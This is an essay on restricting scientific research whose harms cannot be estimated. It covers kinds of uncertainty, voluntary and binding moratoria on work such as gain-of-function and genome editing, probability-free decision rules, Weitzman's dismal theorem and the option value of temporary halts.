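# Restricting research whose harms cannot be estimated: moratoria, precautionary rules and their bearing on AI research

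## Unknown harms and the tools for restricting research

Restrictions on scientific research range from promises among colleagues to criminal statutes, and most rest on an estimate of harm. Suppose a hospital proposes a trial of a drug that doctors have already given to 20,000 patients, 100 of whom developed liver damage. The ethics committee can estimate the risk of liver damage at 1 in 200, weigh it against the benefit and tell each volunteer the odds. Now suppose a laboratory proposes to build a mirror bacterium, a self-replicating cell made from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. No such cell has ever existed, so a committee would have no past cases from which to estimate the risk, and nobody can be sure that biologists have thought of every possible harm.

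Scientists, funders, legislatures and treaty bodies have halted or limited research whose harms they could not estimate. In the 1970s they restricted work on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genetic material from different organisms. They have since restricted experiments that make viruses more dangerous, the editing of human embryos and schemes to cool the planet. Whether they had good reason depends partly on what kind of ignorance they faced, and economists and policy researchers have spent a century distinguishing the kinds.

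### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Discussions of unknown harms usually start with the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too close to unique for anyone to assemble such a group. Grouping makes losses more predictable, so an insurer with ten thousand houses can treat fires as a regular cost. Knight conceded, however, that when only a single instance is at stake, there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty, since people turn their opinions into odds anyway.

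Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage took a similar thought much further. In their approach, a person's bets reveal their probabilities, and anyone whose bets satisfy a few rules of consistency has a probability for every event, including events with no past record. If that is right, the committee faced with the mirror bacterium does have a figure after all, given by the odds at which its members would bet.

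In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a choice that causes trouble for this view. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. You can win $100 if a red ball comes out, or $100 if a black one does. Many people pick red. Then you can win $100 on "red or yellow", or $100 on "black or yellow". Many of the same people now pick "black or yellow". Each choice looks sensible, since each favours the bet whose odds the player knows (30 in 90, then 60 in 90). But the first choice implies that

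p(red) > p(black)

and the second implies that

p(red) + p(yellow) < p(black) + p(yellow).

Take p(yellow) from both sides of the second line and it contradicts the first. No set of probabilities fits both choices.

Ellsberg gathered these answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he could point to a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. When he showed people the contradiction in their choices, a number of them, including Savage, still wanted to keep those choices. This shows that careful people treat the quality of their evidence as separate from the odds they would quote if pressed, though it does not prove that their choices are rational. Ellsberg called poor quality of evidence "ambiguity", and he listed the results of research and development among the things likely to be ambiguous.

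Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) acknowledge in *Towards inclusive social appraisal* that Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, still hold that subjective probabilities are the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. Other theorists reply that sometimes there is no firm basis for a probability, and that writing one down is pretence. Although an individual can always name odds, a regulator has to defend its odds to people who hold different ones, and the Bayesian position seems to leave that difficulty unresolved. Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, illustrated the problem in a 2010 essay in *Nature* by comparing 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a mature field for this kind of work. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders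 of magnitude, and a minister could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

Stirling's own scheme is a four-cell matrix based on how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probabilities. The version here adds a research case to each cell.

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities well founded | Risk: a trial of a long-used drug | Ambiguity: heritable genome editing |
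| Probabilities poorly founded | Uncertainty: gain-of-function research | Ignorance: mirror life |

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, and the disputed kind makes the agent more dangerous. The feared event is that an altered influenza virus escapes and spreads between people, but experts dispute how likely that is. Edward Parson, a legal scholar, reports in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that analogies with better-understood processes gave, at best, very weak upper limits on the probability.

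Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that doctors then use to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. It fits its cell less neatly. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes two technical unknowns: whether the editing tool cuts only where it should, and whether a cut in the right place has only the intended effect. Laboratory work could in principle turn both into measured rates. People would then still disagree about how safe is safe enough, who should bear the costs, and whether parents should make such changes at all. That remainder is what Stirling means by ambiguity. (Ellsberg's ambiguity, thin evidence about the odds, would count as uncertainty in Stirling's scheme.)

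Mirror life belongs under ignorance because it is unclear what all the possible outcomes are. Biologists have named some ways a mirror organism could do harm, and those arguably belong in the uncertainty cell. But as Stirling and colleagues point out, every new technology involves some ignorance, so the cells are better read as aspects of a case than as categories for sorting cases.

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use a broader term, "deep uncertainty", that covers most of this ground. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as the condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. For research on things that have never existed, it makes sense to add the list of possible outcomes to this definition. It also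 helps to leave out disputes about values, because people have those even over well-measured risks. Deep uncertainty then means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the full list of outcomes. Ignorance is the kind of deep uncertainty in which there are outcomes nobody has thought of.

A harm that cannot be estimated now may become estimable if the question is defined better or new evidence arrives. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which sets out guidance for the European Food Safety Authority, treats an uncertainty as unquantifiable when the question is badly defined or when a particular assessor cannot judge its size from the evidence available at the time. Until an estimate is possible, a decision-maker can either use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is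 least bad, or restrict the research while waiting.

### How restrictions differ

A restriction is binding if someone other than the researcher can impose a sanction for breaking it, such as prosecution, loss of a licence or loss of funds. Without such a sanction it is voluntary, whatever its wording. Newspapers and scientists use "moratorium" for both, which has caused confusion. When Eric Lander and other scientists called in 2019 for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, they described it as a voluntary pledge. Dratwa and Prainsack (2019), in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, found this puzzling, since legislatures often pass moratoria as laws. Israel's moratorium on human reproductive cloning is a law. British insurers, by contrast, promised not to use customers' genetic test results and could withdraw the promise at any time.

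Many of the famous scientific moratoria were voluntary, like the insurers' promise and unlike Israel's statute. Biologists held back from some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s by agreement, and the 2015 call to refrain from editing human embryos for clinical use was also voluntary. Researchers may still observe a voluntary halt, but they break no law by ignoring it.

A government prohibition on funding certain experiments binds laboratories that take government money, because the government can withhold it, but privately funded work remains lawful unless another rule forbids it. Parson thinks such prohibitions have influence beyond their legal force, since private funders give weight to public agencies' decisions on risk. That is plausible where most of a field depends on public grants, and less so where companies pay for the leading work.

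How long a restriction lasts is separate from whether it is legally binding. A moratorium is meant to be temporary, while a ban has no planned end. Dratwa and Prainsack observe that governments tend to choose moratoria when they have no objection in principle but need time to learn when a technology would be safe, or to decide whether to prohibit it. A moratorium's exit condition, the event, date or finding that ends it, can be very vague. The 2015 call on embryo editing asked scientists to investigate and understand the safety problems before anyone sanctioned clinical attempts, "if ever", but did not specify how much understanding would be enough. Guttinger calls the measure a "ban" throughout while describing it as partial and temporary, so a restriction's label is a poor guide to how long it will last.

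Restrictions also differ in what they aim at:

- A restriction on knowledge stops people from finding something out, or from publishing it, whatever method they use.
- A restriction on experiments forbids a procedure, such as making a virus more transmissible, but leaves scientists free to study the same question another way.
- A restriction on applications lets laboratory work go on and stops its use in patients, fields or the atmosphere.

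Restrictions on knowledge conflict most directly with freedom of inquiry, which some countries write into their constitutions. Restrictions on applications let research continue, and that research can supply the evidence for lifting them. The 2015 call, for example, discouraged clinical use of the editing tool but encouraged laboratory studies of how well it worked.

Guttinger illustrates the advantage with the old rule against using personal electronic devices during take-off and landing. Regulators feared, on little or no evidence, that the signals would interfere with an aircraft's electronics. Manufacturers then ran aircraft through take-off and landing procedures on the ground, and the results helped to end the rule. This worked because engineers could study the danger without exposing passengers to it.

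A rule against applications would not prevent a mirror bacterium from escaping the laboratory, because the hazard exists as soon as someone has made the bacterium. To prevent an escape, a restriction has to cover the experiment that creates it or the steps leading up to that experiment. The restriction then also prevents researchers from gathering some of the evidence that might show it to be unnecessary.

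Restrictions are also hard to draft, because a rule must define what it covers. Parson warns that some names, such as "synthetic biology", "climate engineering" and "artificial intelligence", group activities with quite different dangers. A rule based on such a name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Small changes in method may also put research outside the rule, as Parson says happened with clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

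### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* reproduces his best-known formulation, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He went on to say that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

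Parson explains that an early technology keeps changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built products from it, sold them widely and adjusted their lives around them. That experience shows regulators what they ought to control, but it also gives firms, workers and customers an interest in leaving things alone. Collingridge, who had nuclear power and the car in mind, recommended choosing technologies that society can correct cheaply after a mistake.

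Parson does not think the record supports the dilemma's literal implication that technology cannot be controlled. Regulators have done well with new technologies that do harm by familiar routes, such as known pollutants, and with civil aviation, where designers build in layers of protection without fully understanding how every accident might unfold. He puts scientific research in a separate group, where knowledge is very poor but control is unusually strong. Public agencies fund much of the research and review proposals before work starts. The researchers are often few and know one another, so they can argue about a danger in detail.

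Parson's examples are recombinant DNA, the influenza experiments, and particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN, which a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. The DNA work and the collider experiments went ahead after expert reviews, and the feared catastrophes did not occur. The influenza work was still under an American funding moratorium when he wrote. Parson acknowledges that the absence of disaster proves little, since the reviewers may have judged the dangers correctly or may have performed a ritual and been lucky.

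A restriction on early research acts at the first stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is easier to control but its effects are poorly understood. It can also prolong that ignorance, because research is how people learn about effects. A halt that covers every experiment on a subject can keep society from learning enough to decide what to do. This is a reason to draw restrictions narrowly where the danger can be studied safely. Where it can't, someone has to choose between continued ignorance and an experiment whose worst result may be irreversible.

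### The main cases

| Research | Year | Who imposed it | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | Scientists, through a US National Academy of Sciences committee | Voluntary | Ended 1975–76; safety guidelines followed |
| Mirror life | 2024 | Scientists, in a published call | Voluntary | No end date set |
| Gain-of-function (influenza) | 2012 | Influenza researchers | Voluntary | Ended 2013 |
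| Gain-of-function | 2014 | US government | Binding on federally funded work only | Lifted 2017 |
| Gain-of-function | 2025 | US president, by executive order | Binding on federally funded work only | Signed May 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing | 1997 | Council of Europe, by convention | Binding on states that ratify | In force since 1999 |
| Heritable genome editing | 2015 | Scientists, in published calls | Voluntary | Breached 2018; new call 2019 |
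| Geoengineering | 2010 | Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity | Not binding | Reaffirmed 2016 |
| Gene drives (inserted genes that spread through wild populations) | 2018 | Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity | Not binding | Conditions on release; no moratorium |

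## Decision rules that work without probabilities

The scientists and officials who imposed the halts in the table above often had no agreed probability for the harm they feared. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing without probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, traces these rules to work by Abraham Wald, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Savage around 1950. He recalls that the rules prevailed for about a decade, until theorists noticed that they often recommended unacceptable decisions. Most theorists then switched to maximising expected utility, which requires probabilities. The older rules have since returned in arguments about precaution, where people lack those probabilities.

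### Four rules and one table

Suppose a committee must decide whether a laboratory may run an experiment. The members can describe three ways things might turn out (decision theorists call them states) and give each result a rough value in arbitrary units.

| | Benign | Recoverable harm | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −50 | −1000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the committee chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of proceeding is −1000 and the worst outcome of halting is 0, so the committee halts. The members only need to rank the outcomes, without saying how much worse a catastrophe is than a recoverable accident.

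Under minimax regret, the committee picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best choice available in that state. Halting has a regret of 100 if the research turns out benign, and proceeding has a regret of 1000 if it turns out catastrophic. The committee halts again, but this time it needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because calculating regret requires subtracting one outcome's value from another's.

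Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The committee puts a weight α, between 0 and 1, on the best outcome of each option and the remaining weight, 1 − α, on the worst. Proceeding then scores 100α − 1000(1 − α) and halting scores 0, so the committee proceeds only if α exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, and few people are that optimistic. The weight reflects the members' temperament, and they cannot determine it from evidence about the experiment.

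The committee finds an expected value by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. If recoverable harm is left out for simplicity and p is the chance of catastrophe, proceeding is worth 100(1 − p) − 1000p, which is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the experts will say only that p is between 1% and 20%, proceeding is worth 89 at the bottom of that range and −120 at the top, so the committee can't use the calculation to decide whether to proceed.

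Maximin and minimax regret agree about this experiment, but they can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Depending on which of three scientific opinions is right, adding iron acetate would save the lake, be unnecessary or be useless. It would also harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome of treatment is −17, because the lake could die anyway and the animals would be harmed. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest possible regret from doing nothing is 7, if treatment would have saved the lake, and the largest from treatment is 5, so minimax regret favours treatment.

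Hansson thinks that doing nothing is the precautionary choice, because treatment could lead to the worse result. Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret, which they prefer because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through caution. This makes the rule attractive for judging a halt on research, since the main loss from a halt is usually the benefits the research would have produced.

### Adding a fourth state

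The committee's table may omit a state in which the experiment would lead to the only effective vaccine against a pandemic that is already on its way. In that state, proceeding has a value of 100 and halting has a value of −1000.

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1000, so maximin gives a tie. The largest regret from proceeding is still 1000, in the catastrophic state. The largest regret from halting has risen to 1100, the gap between 100 and −1000 when the vaccine is needed, so minimax regret switches to proceeding. The Hurwicz rule also switches to proceeding, because the worst cases are tied and proceeding has the better best case, so it wins at any weight above zero on the best case.

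| Rule | Three states | With the fourth state |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt | Tie |
| Minimax regret | Halt | Proceed |
| Hurwicz | Proceed if the weight on the best case exceeds 10/11 | Proceed at any weight above 0 |
| Expected value (without recoverable harm) | Proceed if the chance of catastrophe is below 1/11 | The limit rises with the chance that the vaccine is needed |

The laboratory is the same in both columns, but the case for halting disappeared once the members wrote down one more possibility, without saying how likely it was. A small change in the numbers would also break maximin's tie. Under maximin, the laboratory should proceed if not having the vaccine would mean a loss of 1001, and halt if the loss would be 999.

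Expected value is much steadier because it gives unlikely states little weight, whereas a rule without probabilities counts a far-fetched state as much as a likely one. If r is the chance that the vaccine is needed, the committee should proceed when p is below (100 + 1000r)/1100. A 1% chance of needing the vaccine raises this limit from about 9.1% to 10%, and a one-in-a-million chance hardly changes it.

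Minimax regret also depends on the list of options. Suppose that, in the example with the first three states, the committee could also choose a reckless programme that yields 1200 if the research is benign, −2000 if it is catastrophic, and otherwise the same as the ordinary experiment. The best outcome in the benign state is now 1200, so the largest regret becomes 1200 for halting and 1100 for the ordinary experiment. Under this rule, the committee should now go ahead with the ordinary experiment, even though the only change is the addition of a programme it has no intention of approving.

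People on either side of a dispute can get the verdict they want from maximin or minimax regret by adding a row or a column to the decision table, and neither rule includes a test for when the table is complete. This matters most under ignorance, because both rules need a list of possible outcomes even though they don't need probabilities, and nobody has a full list for something like mirror life.

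### When maximin might be reasonable

Few people would defend maximin for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it for some decisions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using conditions that John Rawls had laid down when he relied on the rule in his theory of justice. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the conditions are the first four premises here:

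1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes on the list are realistic, so that only credible threats count.
5. When all four conditions hold, it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case.

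Conclusion: if an experiment meets the conditions, and halting has the better worst case, the committee should halt.

Without probabilities, the committee cannot calculate expected value, the main alternative to maximin. If the potential gains matter little, the committee gives up little by being cautious, and the unacceptable outcomes give it a reason to be. Gardiner's example is a householder who pays a modest insurance premium to rule out ruin, though this is slightly awkward because fire insurers have good records of how often houses burn. He thinks the dispute over climate precautions is about whether these conditions hold, including which outcomes are unacceptable.

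For research, the claim that the gains matter little is the hardest to accept. People fund research because they hope for large gains, and patients with a fatal disease will not regard a cure as a small one. Jonathan Aldred has suggested reading the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reading would cover research with large benefits, but it comes close to assuming what the argument was supposed to show.

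Harsanyi objects to maximin with an example about choosing a job. You live in New York and can have a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job you must fly out the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, you should therefore stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi argues that the rule violates a continuity requirement. A crash should influence your choice less as it becomes less likely, but under maximin it keeps its full influence as long as it is possible.

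The example does not count against Gardiner's restricted version, because airlines have accident records and the applicant cares a great deal about the better job. But Harsanyi was answering Rawls, so he also addressed restricted versions. He granted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but said this happens only when its choices maximise expected utility or nearly do so.

The payoff table partly supports him. If the benefit of the research is cut from 100 to 1, to meet Gardiner's requirement that the gains be trivial, halting has the higher expected value whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,001. Members who are confident that the chance is above 0.1% need no special rule, even if they can't be more precise. If they think it is lower, maximin and expected value give different answers, and it is far from obvious that maximin's is better. Gardiner's conditions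 make the exact probability matter less, but it still matters whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

The committee must decide which catastrophes are realistic enough to count. If "realistic" means having a probability above some threshold, it needs the kind of estimate it was supposed to lack. The philosopher David Resnik proposes judging whether a threat is plausible by scientific considerations such as coherence, analogy, precedent and explanatory power. A mirror bacterium would probably pass, since biologists can describe ways in which it might do harm, whereas a fear that 5G phone masts damage health probably would not, because it lacks a credible mechanism. But Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, and allows that a threat may be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. If the committee combines this test with maximin, Harsanyi's objection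 applies again, because a threat that everyone considers almost impossible could determine the decision.

Whatever the test is, the committee has to apply it as carefully to disasters that a halt might allow as to those the experiment might cause. If the pandemic that only this vaccine could stop is realistic, then halting also has an unacceptable outcome, and Gardiner's argument no longer supports a halt. I suspect that in practice people usually examine the risks of the experiment more closely than those of a halt.

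Others doubt that precaution comes down to one rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several practices in navigational systems that together are supposed to match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) allows giving worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else, and it bases precaution on an aversion to risk instead of to unknown odds. The difference could matter when a halt is due to end, because once researchers have measured the odds, someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight still has reason for special caution, while someone who dislikes only unknown odds does not.

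In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) thinks the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but finds it attractive under some conditions, including when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all. He was still unsure what to do in that situation when he wrote *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), and he describes that paper's closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

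### Harms with no known upper limit

Maximizing expected utility can itself lead to extreme caution if outcomes do not become unlikely fast enough as they get worse. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

Suppose future consumption depends on something whose spread is unknown, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Analysts must infer the spread from a finite number of observations, and catastrophes are rare among them, so they must average over many possible spreads, including very wide ones. This averaging leaves more probability on extreme outcomes than a bell curve would, which statisticians call a fat tail. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value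 of one more unit of consumption to the people living through it rises exponentially. Because that value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit, however many observations analysts have.

To keep the sum finite, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption. The floor depends on a parameter λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. It resembles the "value of a statistical life" that economists use for safety measures, applied to a whole civilisation. The theorem is

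lim (λ → ∞) E[M | λ] = +∞

where E[M] is the amount of consumption people would give up today to secure one extra unit in the future. In words, the more highly a society values its survival, the more it should pay now to protect the future, and the amount has no ceiling. Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 times a person's consumption for an ordinary human life. For civilisation it is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how much.

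Weitzman cared more about what happens when an analyst removes the infinite expected loss from his theorem than about the infinity itself. An analyst can cap the damage or cut off the tail, but then the answer depends on where the cap or cut goes, and the evidence does not settle that. He thought the only legitimate way around this problem was strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a drug trial, which can injure its volunteers and not many others. It matters more for an organism that copies itself and spreads, because the damage has no such obvious limit. Weitzman called his result a "generalized precautionary principle" and concluded that, other things being equal, extreme harms are harder to ignore when estimates of them are vaguer.

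In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) uses a simplified model to show how fat the tail must be for the theorem to hold. People's aversion to risk must exceed one plus a number that measures how quickly the tail thins out. Nordhaus estimated that number at about 2.3 to 4.5, mainly from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If it is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe and higher than the value of 2 that Weitzman suggests.

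His other objections do not depend on the data. In the theorem, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. The theorem also ignores whether any policy could prevent the harm. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the chance of one arriving would be no reason to spend money trying to stop it.

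The output figures seem weak evidence about unprecedented catastrophes, since no country's post-1950 record contains one. The asteroid example is harder to answer. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) responds to the first version of the criticism. In it, Weitzman said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form. He also pointed out that standard climate calculations, including Nordhaus's, can change dramatically when an analyst assumes a different cost for very high temperatures. Nordhaus accepts that analysts must watch for extreme outcomes, though he had found "no loaded gun".

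The missing policy is probably the most serious gap for research. If an experiment might cause a disaster with no known limit, but might also be the only way to avert one, the expected losses from running it and from not running it can both grow without limit. The theorem cannot determine which is larger.

### Assigning a probability anyway

If each committee member used the odds at which he or she would bet, as a Bayesian might propose instead of special rules, the verdict could depend on how members averaged the experts' range of 1% to 20%, even if all their probabilities were coherent. One member takes the arithmetic mean of the two ends, 10.5%, finds that proceeding has an expected value of −15.5, and votes to halt. Another prefers the geometric mean for numbers so far apart, gets about 4.5%, finds an expected value of about 51, and votes to proceed.

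A Bayesian can fairly reply that the committee has to decide somehow, and that members who refuse to give a probability are hiding a judgement they make anyway. But this argument doesn't help them choose which probability to defend.

Theorists of imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Here the set runs from 1% to 20%, and a wide set reflects poor evidence. The committee calculates the expected value of proceeding at every probability in the set and compares it with that of halting. If one option has the higher expected value at every probability, the committee chooses it. If the better option depends on the probability, as it does here, the committee needs a further rule. One such rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value. That minimum is −120 for proceeding and 0 for halting, so the committee halts.

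The same rule explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn, which no single set of odds can account for. The chance of black is anywhere from 0 to 60 in 90. A $100 bet on red has an expected value of about $33, while the same bet on black might be worth nothing, so the player picks red. "Black or yellow" is worth about $67 whatever the mix, while "red or yellow" might be worth only $33, so the player picks "black or yellow". The two choices are consistent because the player never had one fixed probability for black.

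The rule becomes ordinary expected value if the range of probabilities shrinks to a single figure, and maximin if it widens to 0 to 100%. Much of the disagreement between the two camps can therefore be restated as one about how wide the range should be. This seems to me an improvement, because evidence can narrow a range more easily than it can change people's temperaments.

However, the rule can lead people to turn down a certain profit. Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 30% and 70%, and a bookmaker offers two tickets at $40 each. One pays $100 if the event happens and the other pays $100 if it doesn't. Taken separately, each ticket might be worth only $30, so someone who follows the rule turns both down, although together they cost $80 and are certain to pay $100. *Knightian uncertainty*, a forum post, argues against the rule by describing two imaginary Bayesians who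 behave as it recommends but whose starting beliefs make them seem irrational. The ends of the range can also be hard to justify, since an expert who cannot justify a figure of 10% may find it no easier to justify an upper limit of 20%.

The committee can at least use the range to work out what evidence would settle the matter. Proceeding would be the better choice at every probability in the range if new studies brought its top below 1/11, and halting would be better if they brought its bottom above 1/11. If such studies can be done without running the dangerous experiment, the committee can also halt for now and decide when the results are in.

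## What a temporary halt gains

A committee that halts an experiment until better evidence arrives gives up some of the experiment's benefit to make a better-informed decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when this trade is worth making. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Arrow and Fisher wrote about land development, but their reasoning applies to any irreversible step.

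### Why waiting can be worth something

Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming now or wait until next year to decide. Once cleared, the forest can't be restored. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a cost-benefit manual, gives illustrative values for this choice. If the forest turns out to contain very valuable genetic information, keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it next year is worth 140. If it turns out to contain little, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it next year is still worth 140. An owner who waits to find out can choose the better option in either case, while one who clears the land today is left with farmland whatever the forest contained.

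Option value is what someone gains by delaying an irreversible step until they know more. Clearing a forest now gives up that value, so the OECD applies a stricter test than an ordinary cost-benefit study would. Clearing now must be better than waiting, not only better than preserving the forest for ever.

In symbols, with E standing for the average over what might turn out to be true,

option value = E[max(proceed, refrain)] − max(E[proceed], E[refrain]).

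The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the best average result available to someone who has to choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because people who learn something useless can ignore it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that this does not depend on any dislike of risk. He admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have made the mistake of replacing an uncertain benefit with its average before choosing.

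### A two-period example

This time the committee can let the laboratory experiment go ahead now or halt it for one period. As before, the experiment is worth 100 if benign and −1000 if catastrophic, p is the chance of catastrophe, and there are no recoverable accidents. A halt multiplies any later value by 0.9, because the benefits arrive late. If the members learn during the halt that the experiment would be catastrophic, they drop it and get 0.

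- Proceeding now is worth 100(1 − p) − 1000p, or 100 − 1100p.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 100(1 − p) if the members are certain to learn the truth.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × (100 − 1100p) if they learn nothing and then go ahead anyway.

At p = 5%, these come to 45, 85.5 and 40.5. Most real halts fall somewhere between the last two, so let q be the probability that the members learn the truth during the halt. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (100 − 1100p + 1000pq), and for p below 1/11 it beats proceeding now if

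q > (1 − 11p) / (90p).

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Proceed now | Wait, certain to learn | Wait, learn nothing | Chance of learning needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | 40.5 | 10% |
| 2% | 78 | 88.2 | 70.2 | 43% |
| 1% | 89 | 89.1 | 80.1 | 99% |

The answer still depends on p, which nobody knows. A halt with a one-in-five chance of teaching anything is well worthwhile if p is 5%, but not if p is 1%. If p is above 1/11, the committee loses nothing by waiting, because proceeding has an expected loss. So if experts can say only that p lies between 1% and 20%, the chance of learning needed to justify the halt could be anywhere from near certainty to zero.

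A halt with an even chance of revealing the truth lowers the dividing line for p from 1/11 to 1/56, or about 1.8%. An expert who can't say whether p is 3% or 15% can't help decide whether the experiment is worth doing, but both figures favour waiting.

When p is below 1/101 (just under 1%), a halt brings a net loss even if learning is certain. At p = 0.5%, the knowledge is worth 4.5, but the delay loses 9.45. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected the economist Myrick Freeman for confusing the value of learning, which is never negative, with the net gain from waiting, which can be. Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversibility alone was a reason to refrain. Traeger (2014) likewise distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting. At p = 2%, the value of learning is 18 (88.2 less 70.2), but the net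 value of waiting, which is the figure an argument for a moratorium should use, is only 10.2 (88.2 less 78).

Members who refuse to use probabilities can still apply minimax regret to the example. If learning is certain, the largest regret is 1000 for proceeding now, 100 for a ban and 10 for a temporary halt, so the rule favours the halt. But if the studies might fail, and the members would then refuse permission, the halt's largest regret rises to 100 and it ties with the ban. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* reworks the theory with maximin and total uncertainty. Its results are similar to the standard ones, though the quantities differ in important ways.

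The example also treats the experiment as a single step. Harm from asbestos or carbon dioxide builds up with use, so people must decide how much to use and when. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that the prospect of better science then gives people two opposing reasons. One is to put off sacrifices until they know whether those sacrifices are needed ("learn then act"). The other is to cut back early, because people who plan to adjust later will carry more risk in the meantime ("act then learn"). The second reason outweighs the first only if prudence, the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. For a standard family of preferences, this means a risk-aversion coefficient below 1. At the value of 2 that Weitzman suggested for climate policy, expecting better science would justify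 using more of the substance now.

The argument for a halt is stronger when the danger depends on a single step, such as making the first mirror bacterium, than when the work does a little more harm each time someone repeats it.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The chance of learning depends on what people do during the halt, and on whether anyone can study the danger while the research is stopped.

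In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use the term "learning by waiting" for knowledge that arrives without anyone seeking it. One of their examples is a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed. Arrow and Fisher's original model relied on such learning, but Fisher and Hanemann consider this unrealistic, since someone usually has to decide to look for information and pay for the search. Learning by waiting seems especially unlikely for research on things that have never existed, because there are no side effects to observe. Better instruments or discoveries in other fields might still make a halt useful, though the committee can't count on them.

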